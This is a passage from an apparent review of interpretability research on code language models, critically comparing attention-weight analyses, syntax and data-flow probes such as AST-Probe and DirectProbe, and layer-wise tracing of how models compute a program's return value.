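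Attention that looks sensible also doesn't show that a model works. When summarising Java, GraphCodeBERT gave method names almost the same attention score as CodeBERT did (41.0), but its summaries were far worse. They scored 5.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, against CodeBERT's 17.65. However, Mohammadkhani and colleagues found that attention to the task's most important category tended to be lower on easy inputs where a model did badly. The drop was considerable for translation and smaller for summaries.

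Another problem with reading these weights as attribution scores is that the decoder attends to the encoder's final hidden states, after many layers have mixed information across tokens. The hidden state at the method's name may contain information from the whole body, so a high weight on it doesn't show that the name itself mattered.

### The dispute over the threshold

Wan and colleagues left the effect of the 0.3 threshold for future work. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* took up the question in 2024, using 3,000 Python functions and a wider range of models. It calls the threshold arbitrary and notes that a study of language models for proteins had used the same one. Very few weights are that large (all figures are percentages):

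| Size of weight | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | 59.13 | 70.30 | 67.28 | 51.92 |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 39.25 | 28.58 | 31.88 | 46.23 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.64 |
| above 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

A threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5 per cent of the weights, and the paper's own threshold of 0.05 discards more than 98 per cent. Either threshold would discard most of the weights in a function with hundreds of tokens, because the weights for each token sum to one and so most of them must be tiny.

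The higher threshold of 0.3 creates a more serious problem. Precision stayed high, but recall was very low, so the strong links covered only a small part of the program's syntax. The heads with the best precision often did little more than link each token to the next. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the best F-score had a more varied pattern.

The criticism of next-token links doesn't fully apply to Wan and colleagues, who say in a footnote that they excluded adjacent tokens from the syntactic relations they counted. A head that linked only neighbours would have gained nothing on their measure. The criticism about recall still applies, because they didn't report recall for these links.

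*A Critical Study* chose 0.05 because most heads had their highest F-score there. It then picked the head with the best F-score in each layer, but even these heads covered only 30 to 40 per cent of the syntactic relations and about 50 per cent of the data-flow relations. Larger models did no better, and CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, covered almost none of the relations in its deeper layers. CodeRL, a version of CodeT5 trained with feedback from test cases, writes better code than the original but covered no more of the relations.

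The recall of single heads doesn't support the paper's conclusion that attention fails to encode most of the relations in code. If each of the 12 heads in a CodeBERT layer specialised in different relations, the layer could cover far more than its best head does. Counting the relations found by at least one head would test this, although with enough heads some matches would occur by chance.

### Why the two studies disagree about deep layers

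In CodeBERT and other encoders, *A Critical Study* found that coverage fell in the deeper layers, which is where Wan and colleagues had found the best alignment. The two studies used different thresholds and picked their best heads by different measures. Suppose a program has 200 syntactic relations:

| Invented head | Links above the threshold | Matching links | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
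| Deep layer | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Early layer | 150 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The deep head has higher precision, while the early head has higher recall and F-score, so both findings can be true of CodeBERT. Its deep heads may make a few strong, mostly syntactic links, while its earlier heads make many weaker ones that cover more of the tree. *A Critical Study* adds that its result fits work by Grishina and colleagues, who used CodeBERT's early layers to classify code better and more efficiently.

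### Links between keywords and names

To find out which relations were missing, *A Critical Study* used graph edit distance, the number of links to add or delete to turn a head's graph into the program's graph. It compared each head with the full syntax graph and with a smaller graph containing only the relations between syntactic tokens, such as `for` and `in`. The distance per token was 1.5 to 2 times as large for the full graph. The paper concludes that attention doesn't encode the relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers, such as `for` and `x`. In one example, a CodeBERT head linked `if` to `is` in the same condition but not to the variable `ignore`.

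The size of the gap is less clear than this suggests. When the researchers switch to the full graph, each added relation that a head already has lowers the edit distance by one, and each that it lacks raises it by one, so the distance rises whenever the head has fewer than half of them. The increase shows that many are missing, but the distance would still rise even if a head had a third of them. Averaging the weights of split names may also have removed some relations.

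*A Critical Study* argues that without these links, models cannot work out which branch of a program will run, and that this may be a fundamental limit of transformers on coding tasks. But information can reach a token in two steps. If `is` takes in information about `ignore` in one layer, `if` can get it from `is` in a later one. An attention map shows only direct transfers within one layer, so a missing link doesn't prove that the information never arrives. The paper's analysis of hidden states tests this more directly.

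### Large weights on short vectors

A large weight may also transfer very little, because some value vectors are close to zero. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied this point to CodeBERT, following work by Kobayashi and colleagues on models of natural language. (This is a different Sharma from the one who trained BERT on Java.) A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, and within each head it is a sum over tokens, so researchers can separate out what token *s* adds to token *t*:

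```
contribution of s to t = weight(t, s) × f(s)
size of contribution   = weight(t, s) × ‖f(s)‖
```

Here *f(s)* is the value vector of *s* after the head's output matrix has converted it to the dimension of a hidden state, and ‖*f(s)*‖ is its norm, or size. Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.60 and `x` a weight of 0.15, but their vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2. The marker then contributes 0.06 and `x` contributes 0.30, which is five times as much even though `x` has a quarter of the weight.

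Saad and Sharma found this kind of reversal in 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python samples. The markers at the start and end of the input had the highest average weights but contributed less than identifiers and punctuation. Their explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to a token that adds little. The high weights on the markers contradict Sharma and Fard's result for BERT. Differences in the models' training may be the reason, but neither result necessarily holds for encoders in general.

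Saad and Sharma then repeated Wan and colleagues' comparison with the syntax tree, once with the weights and once with the sizes of the contributions. The table gives the share of strong links that joined tokens with the same parent, for the best head in each layer on Python:

| Layer of CodeBERT | Weights (%) | Contributions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
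| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 |

Contributions matched the tree better in most layers, and the best match moved to layer 2. So even with precision as the measure, the claim that syntax is concentrated in the deep layers holds only if one ignores the value vectors.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Saad and Sharma rescaled the contributions to run from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.3 may therefore keep a very different number of links than it does when applied to the weights, and precision depends on that number. They also don't mention excluding adjacent tokens, so heads that link neighbours may account for some of the high scores in the early layers. Even a large contribution may have no effect on the output, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

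### Switching off the heads that link variables

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, tested attention heads this way in two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They looked for heads that connect each use of a variable with its definition, which they call binding heads. A head's binding strength is the total weight that a use gives to the variable's definitions, averaged over many uses:

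```
binding strength of a head = average over uses u of Σ weight(u, v), for every definition v of u
```

In `largest`, a strong binding head would assign a large attention weight from the `best` on line 6 to the `best` on line 2. Both models had only a few such heads, and the pattern was similar for Python and JavaScript.

Zhao and Du then switched off the eight strongest binding heads, about 1 per cent of the heads in either model. The task was to fill in a missing variable name, such as the last one in `return a + b`. As a control, they switched off eight random heads instead:

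| Model and language | Intact | Without the top eight | Without eight random heads | Drop, top eight | Drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.040 | −0.001 |

Removing the binding heads did more damage than removing random heads in all four cases, so the models use the binding heads for the task. But for Llama on Python, removing random heads did more than half as much damage as removing the binding heads. Zhao and Du report neither error bars nor repeated random draws, so it is unclear how much the random result would vary with a different random set of eight heads.

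The drops are also small. Without its eight strongest binding heads, Qwen still scored 0.853 on Python. Other heads may do the same job, or the model may choose many names from other clues, such as which variables usually appear together. The experiment does not show that the heads follow data flow, either. A variable's definition and its uses share a name, so a head that only found earlier copies of a word would also have a high binding strength. Testing programs that reuse one name for two separate variables would help distinguish following data flow from matching names.

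In a second intervention, Zhao and Du trained the models further and rewarded the eight heads for giving more weight to a variable's definition than to other tokens. Llama's Python score rose from 0.335 to 0.362, compared with 0.343 after ordinary training, and Qwen's rose from 0.890 to 0.909, compared with 0.893. The gain was more than twice that of ordinary training in both languages. But another method, which concentrated attention without specifying where, achieved 59 to 83 per cent of the same gain. Zhao and Du also weighted errors on variable names five times as heavily as other errors, which could have improved the scores without any change to the heads.

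## Probing layers for syntax and data flow

Attention maps don't show information that reaches a token in several steps. The token's hidden state contains the result of all those steps, so researchers also use probes to look for a program's structure in hidden states.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, ran one of the first such studies on code models. To find out whether hidden states reveal the type of AST node that a token belongs to, they followed these steps:

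1. Choose a property and label some examples. They parsed methods from large Java projects and collected 10,000 examples, spread evenly over 20 node types.
2. Run the model on each example and save the hidden states after every layer. The model's parameters stay frozen, so the experiment cannot teach it anything.
3. Train a separate classifier for each layer. A linear classifier gives each node type a weighted sum of the vector's entries and picks the type with the highest sum.
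4. Test the classifiers on new examples.
5. Compare the accuracy across layers and models, and with guessing.

With 20 types and 768 entries per hidden state, each classifier has only about 15,000 weights. Such a simple classifier should do well only if the hidden states already contain the answer in an accessible form.

Karmakar and Robbes also probed for the length of the code, its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) and misspelled type names. As a comparison, they included BERT, which had trained only on English. These are the accuracies in per cent:

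| Model | Length | Node type | Complexity | Misspelled types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

BERT beat GraphCodeBERT at naming node types. Karmakar and Robbes thought the most likely reason was that the code models had learned less about code than expected. Another possibility is that the task was too easy. The token `for` nearly always belongs to a loop, so a classifier that only recognises tokens can get many node types right, and a 5 per cent baseline doesn't account for this. The last column, which they present as a test of semantics, is closer to a test of spelling, because they made the invalid types by swapping letters. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023), a larger follow-up with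 15 tasks and eight code models, again found BERT competitive on some tasks.

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) used stricter baselines. In one task, the probe predicted a token's path from the root of the AST, and the baseline always predicted the most common path for that token. For data-flow edges, the baseline predicted the most common relation for that pair of tokens. The probes beat these baselines, and the code models beat BERT on all the syntax and data-flow tasks. So code models hold structural information beyond token identity.

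The probes did little better than the baselines at telling correct solutions to a programming problem from wrong ones. They also depended heavily on punctuation. Hiding it hurt performance on almost every task, while hiding keywords or renaming identifiers usually had little effect. That makes sense for syntax, since brackets and semicolons mark where the parts of a Java program begin and end.

### Matching distances in the tree

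Knowing each token's node type doesn't reveal how the tokens fit together. A structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised for English in 2019, tests whether the distances between hidden states match the distances between tokens in the tree. It learns a matrix *B* that transforms the hidden states so that:

```
‖ B(h_i − h_j) ‖²  ≈  steps between tokens i and j in the tree
```

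*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) defines *B* as a linear map into a space with no more dimensions than the original. Squaring the distance makes it equal the number of steps between two nodes in the tree, if each step is a move of length one at right angles to all the others. In `largest`, the `if` on line 4 is three steps from `x`, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between their vectors would be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

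Wan and colleagues trained structural probes on the models whose attention they had analysed, and measured how well the predicted distances ranked pairs of tokens. They used Spearman correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking. For Python, the correlation was 0.60 with the vectors that CodeBERT looks up before its first layer, when it has not yet combined any tokens. It rose to 0.69 after layer 1 and 0.85 after layer 5. Layer 5 was the best layer in both models, and GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86 there.

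### Rebuilding the whole tree with AST-Probe

Distances say nothing about what kind of construct connects two tokens. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover the complete tree, including the labels on its inner nodes. Their method first turns the tree into a form that a probe can predict:

1. Make the tree binary, so that every inner node has two children. A node with only one child merges with that child, and a node with more than two gets extra "filler" nodes below it.
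2. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, find the lowest node that contains both, and record its height and label. These make up two lists, *d* for heights and *c* for labels.
3. In a third list, *u*, record a label for any token that forms a whole construct by itself, such as `break`.

Lines 4 and 5 of `largest` contain eight tokens and therefore seven gaps:

| Gap | `if` / `x` | `x` / `>` | `>` / `best` | `best` / `:` | `:` / `best` | `best` / `=` | `=` / `x` |
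|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (*d*) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Label (*c*) | if statement | comparison | filler | filler | filler | body + assignment | filler |

Cutting the code at the largest height, then repeating within each part, recovers the tree. The 5 separates `if` from everything else. The 4 then separates `x > best` from `: best = x`, and the 3 separates the colon from the assignment. Removing the filler nodes and splitting the merged ones restores the original AST. Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe doesn't have to predict their exact values.

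The probe predicts the three lists from a syntactic subspace, a small set of directions within the hidden states. It finds this subspace by learning an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of each vector that lies along those directions and drops the rest. If *p* is a token's projected vector:

```
p_i             = B h_i
height of gap i = ‖ p_(i−1) − p_i ‖²
label of gap i  = the label whose learned vector best matches p_(i−1) − p_i
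label of token i = the label whose learned vector best matches p_i
```

The rows of *B* must be at right angles to one another and have length one, so the probe cannot stretch some directions and shrink others. With 128 directions, *B* has about 98,000 entries, and the label vectors add more.

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 functions in each of three languages. A node in the rebuilt tree counted as correct only if it had the right type and the right first and last tokens. These are the F1 scores at each model's best layer:

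| Model | Best layer, Python | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT before its first layer | – | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| CodeBERT with random, untrained layers | 10 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa (trained on English) | 5 | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa | 4 | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeT5 | 7 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERT | 5 | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 4 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

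The gap between trained and untrained layers is large, so training clearly adds useful information to the hidden states. But on Python, RoBERTa, a model of English, achieved about four fifths of GraphCodeBERT's lead over the untrained network, so most of what the probe relies on doesn't require training on code.

Subspaces with 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions gave the best trees, and larger ones gave worse trees. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models store syntax compactly. But the drop for larger subspaces comes partly from their method. A projection onto all 768 dimensions only rotates the vectors, so information unrelated to syntax remains and distorts the distances. A probe that could shrink the irrelevant directions might not get worse with larger subspaces. The result shows that a small subspace is enough to recover much of the tree, but not that the rest of the vector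 contains no syntax.

*CoHalLo* (2025) has since reused this way of encoding trees to help locate hallucinations in generated code.

### What a low score means

Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *DeepCodeProbe*, adapted AST-Probe to four small non-transformer networks. For the three that take syntax trees as input, the probe recovered positions, children and labels with only 8 to 42 per cent accuracy. For FuncGNN, which compares programs through their control-flow graphs (maps of the order in which statements can run), the probe recovered the connections between nodes with 98.5 per cent accuracy, but the nodes' positions and labels with about 40 per cent. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that small models learn the abstractions their task needs instead of the full syntax.

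This is plausible for FuncGNN, since its task depends on how the graphs are connected. But the network also receives those connections as input, so the probe may be finding information that the network merely passed along.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because a probe can fail even when the information is there. When the researchers asked only whether each node had children, accuracy rose to 99 per cent for one network but was 43 per cent for another. On a yes-or-no question, 43 per cent is worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the probe or the scoring rather than a lack of information in the network.

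### Which layers do best?

Studies of encoders mostly agree that the middle layers are best for syntax, but recent work on larger decoders found the opposite:

| Study | Property | Model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troshin and Chirkova | syntax, variable scope, data flow | several small models | usually 4 to 10 |
| Wan and colleagues | distance in the tree | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 5 of 12 |
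| Hernández López and colleagues | whole tree | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Hernández López and colleagues | whole tree | CodeT5 | 6 to 8 of 12 |
| Yin and colleagues | node type of one token | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | the earliest |

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict a token's node type. Accuracy started high, fell to its lowest point around layer 9 of 32 in Llama and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen, and then recovered. They suggest that the middle layers represent what a program does in a form that depends less on the programming language, and that later layers restore the syntax needed to write code. In support, they found that vectors for the same algorithm in different languages were most similar in the middle layers, and that vectors in these layers changed little when they renamed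 a program's variables.

Much of the disagreement with the older studies probably comes from probing for different properties. A token's node type is often obvious from the token itself, and early hidden states are still close to that token's vector. To place two tokens in a tree, a model must first combine information from the surrounding code, which takes several layers. Troshin and Chirkova also found that the best layers depended on the task within the same models. The last layers were best for predicting a hidden variable name, which resembles the models' training task of filling in masked tokens.

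Syntax is often hardest to recover from a model's final layers. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that both syntax and data flow became harder to recover in the last layers of RoCoder, a transformer they used for comparison. A study that reports only the final layer can therefore underestimate what a model encodes about code.

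### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it could learn to solve the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cites this problem as the reason for control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, giving every occurrence of a token the same label. For example, every `best` might be labelled "loop" and every `x` "import". The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each token's label.

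Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. With invented figures:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Large network | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The large network is more accurate, at 0.92, but it also does well on meaningless labels, so its score is weak evidence about the code model. The linear probe's 0.88 is more convincing because that probe is poor at memorising.

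Some early code studies checked for this problem in other ways. Troshin and Chirkova repeated their experiments with a three-layer network in place of the linear probes and got similar results, so extra capacity made little difference. AST-Probe also tested its probe on untrained layers. The probe did not do well on them, as it should have if it could learn to parse from any set of vectors.

None of these checks rules out that the probe learned the grammar and the model didn't. The hidden state of `x` on line 4 might record only that the next token is `>`, and a probe trained on thousands of programs could learn that a name before `>` belongs to a comparison. A control task with random labels doesn't detect this, because those labels don't depend on the neighbouring tokens. A probe on untrained layers may fail only because those layers scramble the neighbours' identities.

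RoBERTa's high score fits this explanation, since a model of English also has to keep track of nearby words. Running the probe on the token embeddings of each token and its neighbours, instead of on hidden states, could test this. If the probe worked nearly as well, the hidden states would add little to its ability to recover the syntax tree.

### DirectProbe and the case against the early results

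*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* uses DirectProbe, a method that Yichu Zhou and Vivek Srikumar published in 2021, instead of training a classifier. DirectProbe groups labelled hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. It then gives each new example the label of the nearest cluster. If the hidden states separate the labels well, these predictions will be accurate. One cluster per label suggests that straight boundaries can separate the labels, while extra clusters suggest that the model arranges the information non-linearly.

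In the main test, each example combined the hidden states of two tokens, the first of them a Python keyword, and the task was to predict their distance in the AST. This distance can separate different kinds of code. In `if x > best`, the keyword is three steps from `x`, but in `if x` it would be only two. The researchers used 1,300 pairs at each distance from 2 to 6, so guessing would give 0.20. These were the accuracies for GraphCodeBERT:

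| Second token | Layer | Distance 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | last | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Any token | 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Identifier | last | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Identifier | 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell with distance and was lower when the second token was an identifier. *A Critical Study* concludes that hidden states don't contain enough information to distinguish types of identifier or subtle differences in syntax.

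That claim is too strong, because even the lowest figure, 0.49, is more than twice what guessing would give. The information is present but incomplete. Not every model is weaker on identifiers, either. In the last layer of CodeT5+ 220M, pairs with an identifier scored higher than pairs with any token at distances 2, 3 and 4, and in CodeGen they scored higher at every distance except 4.

Other results in the same study are much more favourable. When the task was to decide whether a keyword and an identifier had the same parent in the AST, layer 5 of GraphCodeBERT gave accuracies of 0.92 for pairs that did and 0.87 for pairs that didn't. The attention maps seemed to lack links between keywords and identifiers, but the hidden states contain much of that information, so it must reach them by a route the maps don't show, such as through weak links or in several steps.

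The method also detected most data-flow edges. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy was 0.94 for ComesFrom edges and 0.93 for ComputedFrom edges, but only 0.71 for pairs with no edge, so the method often predicted edges that didn't exist. ComesFrom edges may be easy to recognise because both variables have the same name, but this doesn't help with ComputedFrom edges, which usually join variables with different names. GraphCodeBERT was trained on data-flow graphs, but CodeBERT, which wasn't, still scored 0.91 and 0.90 on the two edge types.

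*A Critical Study* also reports that fine-tuned models hold less of this information than pre-trained ones. However, only some fine-tuned models scored lower than the models they started from. Tuning CodeT5 for summarisation lowered accuracy in the last layer from 0.71 to 0.62, averaged over the five distances for pairs with any token. CodeRL, which was trained further on feedback from test cases, scored 0.64, the same as the larger CodeT5 it started from.

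### Why the methods disagree

The conflict between these results and the earlier ones comes largely from what each study measured:

| | Structural probe | AST-Probe | DirectProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fits to the labelled data | a linear map | a projection and label vectors | clusters |
| Can it ignore irrelevant directions? | yes | yes | no |
| Layer in the main results | best | best | last |
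| Measure | ranking of distances | F1 of the rebuilt tree | exact distance, out of five |
| GraphCodeBERT on Python | 0.86 | 0.755 | 0.57 to 0.84 |

Ranking distances is easier than predicting them exactly. Suppose five pairs of tokens have true distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a probe predicts 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.8. The probe ranks the pairs perfectly, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But after rounding, only the first prediction is correct, for an accuracy of 0.20.

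The choice of layer also affects accuracy, in some models by a large margin. For pairs with any token at distance 2, UniXcoder's accuracy was 0.86 at layer 5 but 0.41 at layer 12.

DirectProbe also works with whole hidden states. If AST-Probe is right that a small subspace is enough for syntax, the hundreds of other dimensions add noise to the distances between clusters. DirectProbe would then underestimate what a model encodes, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore those dimensions. A powerful classifier can also err the other way and overestimate what the model encodes. DirectProbe doesn't entirely avoid that problem by doing without a classifier, because it still learns from labelled examples and so may learn part of the task itself.

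*A Critical Study* offers a different explanation. It argues that models encode syntax non-linearly, because DirectProbe usually found about twice as many clusters as labels, and that simple probes are inadequate because they assume a linear encoding. But a linear probe should miss some non-linear information and score too low, so this cannot explain why the earlier studies were more positive. DirectProbe also didn't always find extra clusters. For keywords and identifiers, it found exactly five clusters for the five distances in layer 5 of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, although the closest clusters were not clearly separated.

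The two sides are compatible if their claims are more modest. Small encoders encode much about a program's local structure in their middle layers, but less about the exact relation between distant tokens. There is less evidence for today's larger models, because recent work by Yin and colleagues probed the node types of single tokens rather than the relations between tokens.

### Information the model may not use

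All of these methods read hidden states from outside the model. *From Brewing to Resolution* points out that this doesn't show whether the model's own remaining layers can decode the same information.

If probe scores reflected knowledge that models rely on, models with higher scores should do better on tests of English grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) checked this for 32 open-weight models with three kinds of syntax probe and found no statistically significant relationship between any probe's scores and performance on the tests. Similarly, CodeRL's extra training made it better at writing programs but left its DirectProbe accuracy almost unchanged.

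## Tracing a program's answer through the layers

When a model predicts what a program will return, researchers know what information to look for. At each layer, they can test whether a probe can read the answer from the hidden state and whether the model could finish the task from that hidden state alone. These two tests often first succeed many layers apart.

### The logit lens

A language model normally makes its prediction after the last layer. It rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the same step to earlier hidden states. Adapted from *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), the formula is:

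```
logits at layer ℓ     = W_out · LN(h_ℓ)
prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(logits at layer ℓ)
```

Here *h_ℓ* is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LN is the model's own rescaling and *W_out* is its output matrix. The researcher doesn't train anything.

If a program returns 6, the lens might show an unrelated word after layer 10, `5` after layer 18 and `6` from layer 22 on. The model may have computed the answer before layer 22 but encoded it in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens, which first adjusts each hidden state with a map learned for that layer, did give interpretable predictions there. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that an answer the lens shows can also mislead, because later layers may overwrite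 it.

Both lenses skip the layers between the hidden state and the output, so neither shows what those layers would do with it.

### Letting the model finish without the code

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution* (also circulated as *From Brewing to Resolution*), used the remaining layers themselves as a test. They paired it with an ordinary probe and applied both to 24,300 short Python programs and 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The programs form six equal families: passing a value along, arithmetic, conditionals, nested function calls, loops, and "unrolled" loops, which are the same loops written out as repeated statements. Every program returns a single digit. This loop and its unrolled twin, modelled on the study's examples, both return 6:

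```
def run(n, s, t):              def run():
    p, q = s, t                    p, q = 2, 5
    for i in range(n):             p, q = q, p + 1
        p, q = q, p + 1            p, q = q, p + 1
    return p                       p, q = q, p + 1
                                   return p

out = run(3, 2, 5)             out = run()
# The value of out is "        # The value of out is "
```

The model must predict the token after the comment. Both tests use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can contain information from the whole program.

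At each layer, a linear probe predicts one of the ten digits or an eleventh option, "no single digit". Chen and colleagues trained this eleventh option on similar programs that return larger numbers.

Context-stripped decoding moves the hidden state into a prompt that lacks the code:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after layer ℓ.
2. Run the model on the comment line alone, up to layer ℓ.
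3. Replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the logits.
5. Subtract the logits that the comment line produces without the replacement. This corrects for the comment line's own preferences, especially for the digit 1.

```
probe at layer ℓ                     = softmax( W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ )
context-stripped decoding at layer ℓ = softmax( z_patched − z_comment )
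```

*W_ℓ* and *b_ℓ* are the probe's learned weights, and the two *z* terms are the logits from steps 4 and 5. For the loop above, a model with layers numbered 0 to 27 might give these invented results:

| After layer | Probe | Context-stripped decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no single digit | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 27 | 6 | 6 |

If nothing changes between the rows, the answer is readable from layer 5, where the probe is first right, and usable from layer 16, where both tests are first right together. Chen and colleagues call this 11-layer gap "brewing".

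### How large is the gap?

In 74.2 per cent of samples, the probe was first correct at the same layer as context-stripped decoding or at an earlier one. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the gap between the two averaged 10.7 of the 28 layers. Across models, the gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of the depth.

The definition pushes these averages up. An answer counts as usable only at a layer where the probe is also right, so the gap can never be negative, even if context-stripped decoding succeeded at an earlier layer. Luck could also affect the averages, because each test has 28 chances to produce the right digit. But when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row, the gap still averaged around 10 layers.

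It is less certain that the answer is readable as early as the probe suggests. Some digits are more common answers than others, so a probe could do fairly well in the earliest layers by favouring the common ones. In some programs the answer is also written in the code, and the probe may simply be detecting it there. Chen and colleagues checked the probe's accuracy on new programs but didn't include a control task.

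The results for nested function calls are another reason for caution. The best probe was right for 72 per cent of these programs, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the right answer for only about 31 per cent. The model may compute many answers and then lose them, or the probe may have learned to work some of them out from the inputs.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a stricter baseline, the chance of guessing correctly among the values already in the prompt. When they probed four code models for the final values of variables in real Python programs, accuracy was only 0.9 to 1.2 times this baseline. On CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which models predict what Python functions return, the probes read a function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. A probe that seems to read a computed answer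 may therefore be reading a value already in the prompt.

Probes did better when six models had to track a variable through a program and the prompt didn't state its value. When the models got the value wrong, the probes still recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline. But they never beat the models' own logits, and the correct value was often the model's second-ranked answer.

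So even a real gap between a probe and the output doesn't prove that the model lost the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that always gives option A a logit of 0 and gives option B either −2 or −1, depending on which option is right. The model always picks A, but anyone who sees B's logit can tell the right answer.

### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sort each run by whether the answer became usable and what happened next:

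- **Resolved:** the answer became usable, and the output was right.
- **Overprocessed:** the answer became usable, but the output was wrong.
- **Misresolved:** the answer never became usable, and context-stripped decoding settled on a wrong digit, with an average probability of at least 0.5 over the last quarter of the layers.
- **Unresolved:** the answer never became usable, and no digit reached that level.

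These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the few programs (at most 5.9 per cent of a family) for which the probe was never right:

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditionals | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
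| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

Going from two arithmetic steps to four cut the resolved share from 42.6 to 12.6 per cent and raised the overprocessed share from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent. Going from one function call to three nested ones cut the resolved share from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent, and the unresolved share rose most, from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that extra arithmetic mostly spoils answers that were already usable, while nesting mostly stops answers from becoming usable.

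For nesting, their own figures show both problems. The share of programs whose answer became usable fell from about 79 to 40 per cent, and among those that did, the share with a correct output fell from about 77 to 6 per cent. Guessing a digit would do about as well, so those answers may not really have been usable.

### Testing the categories by intervention

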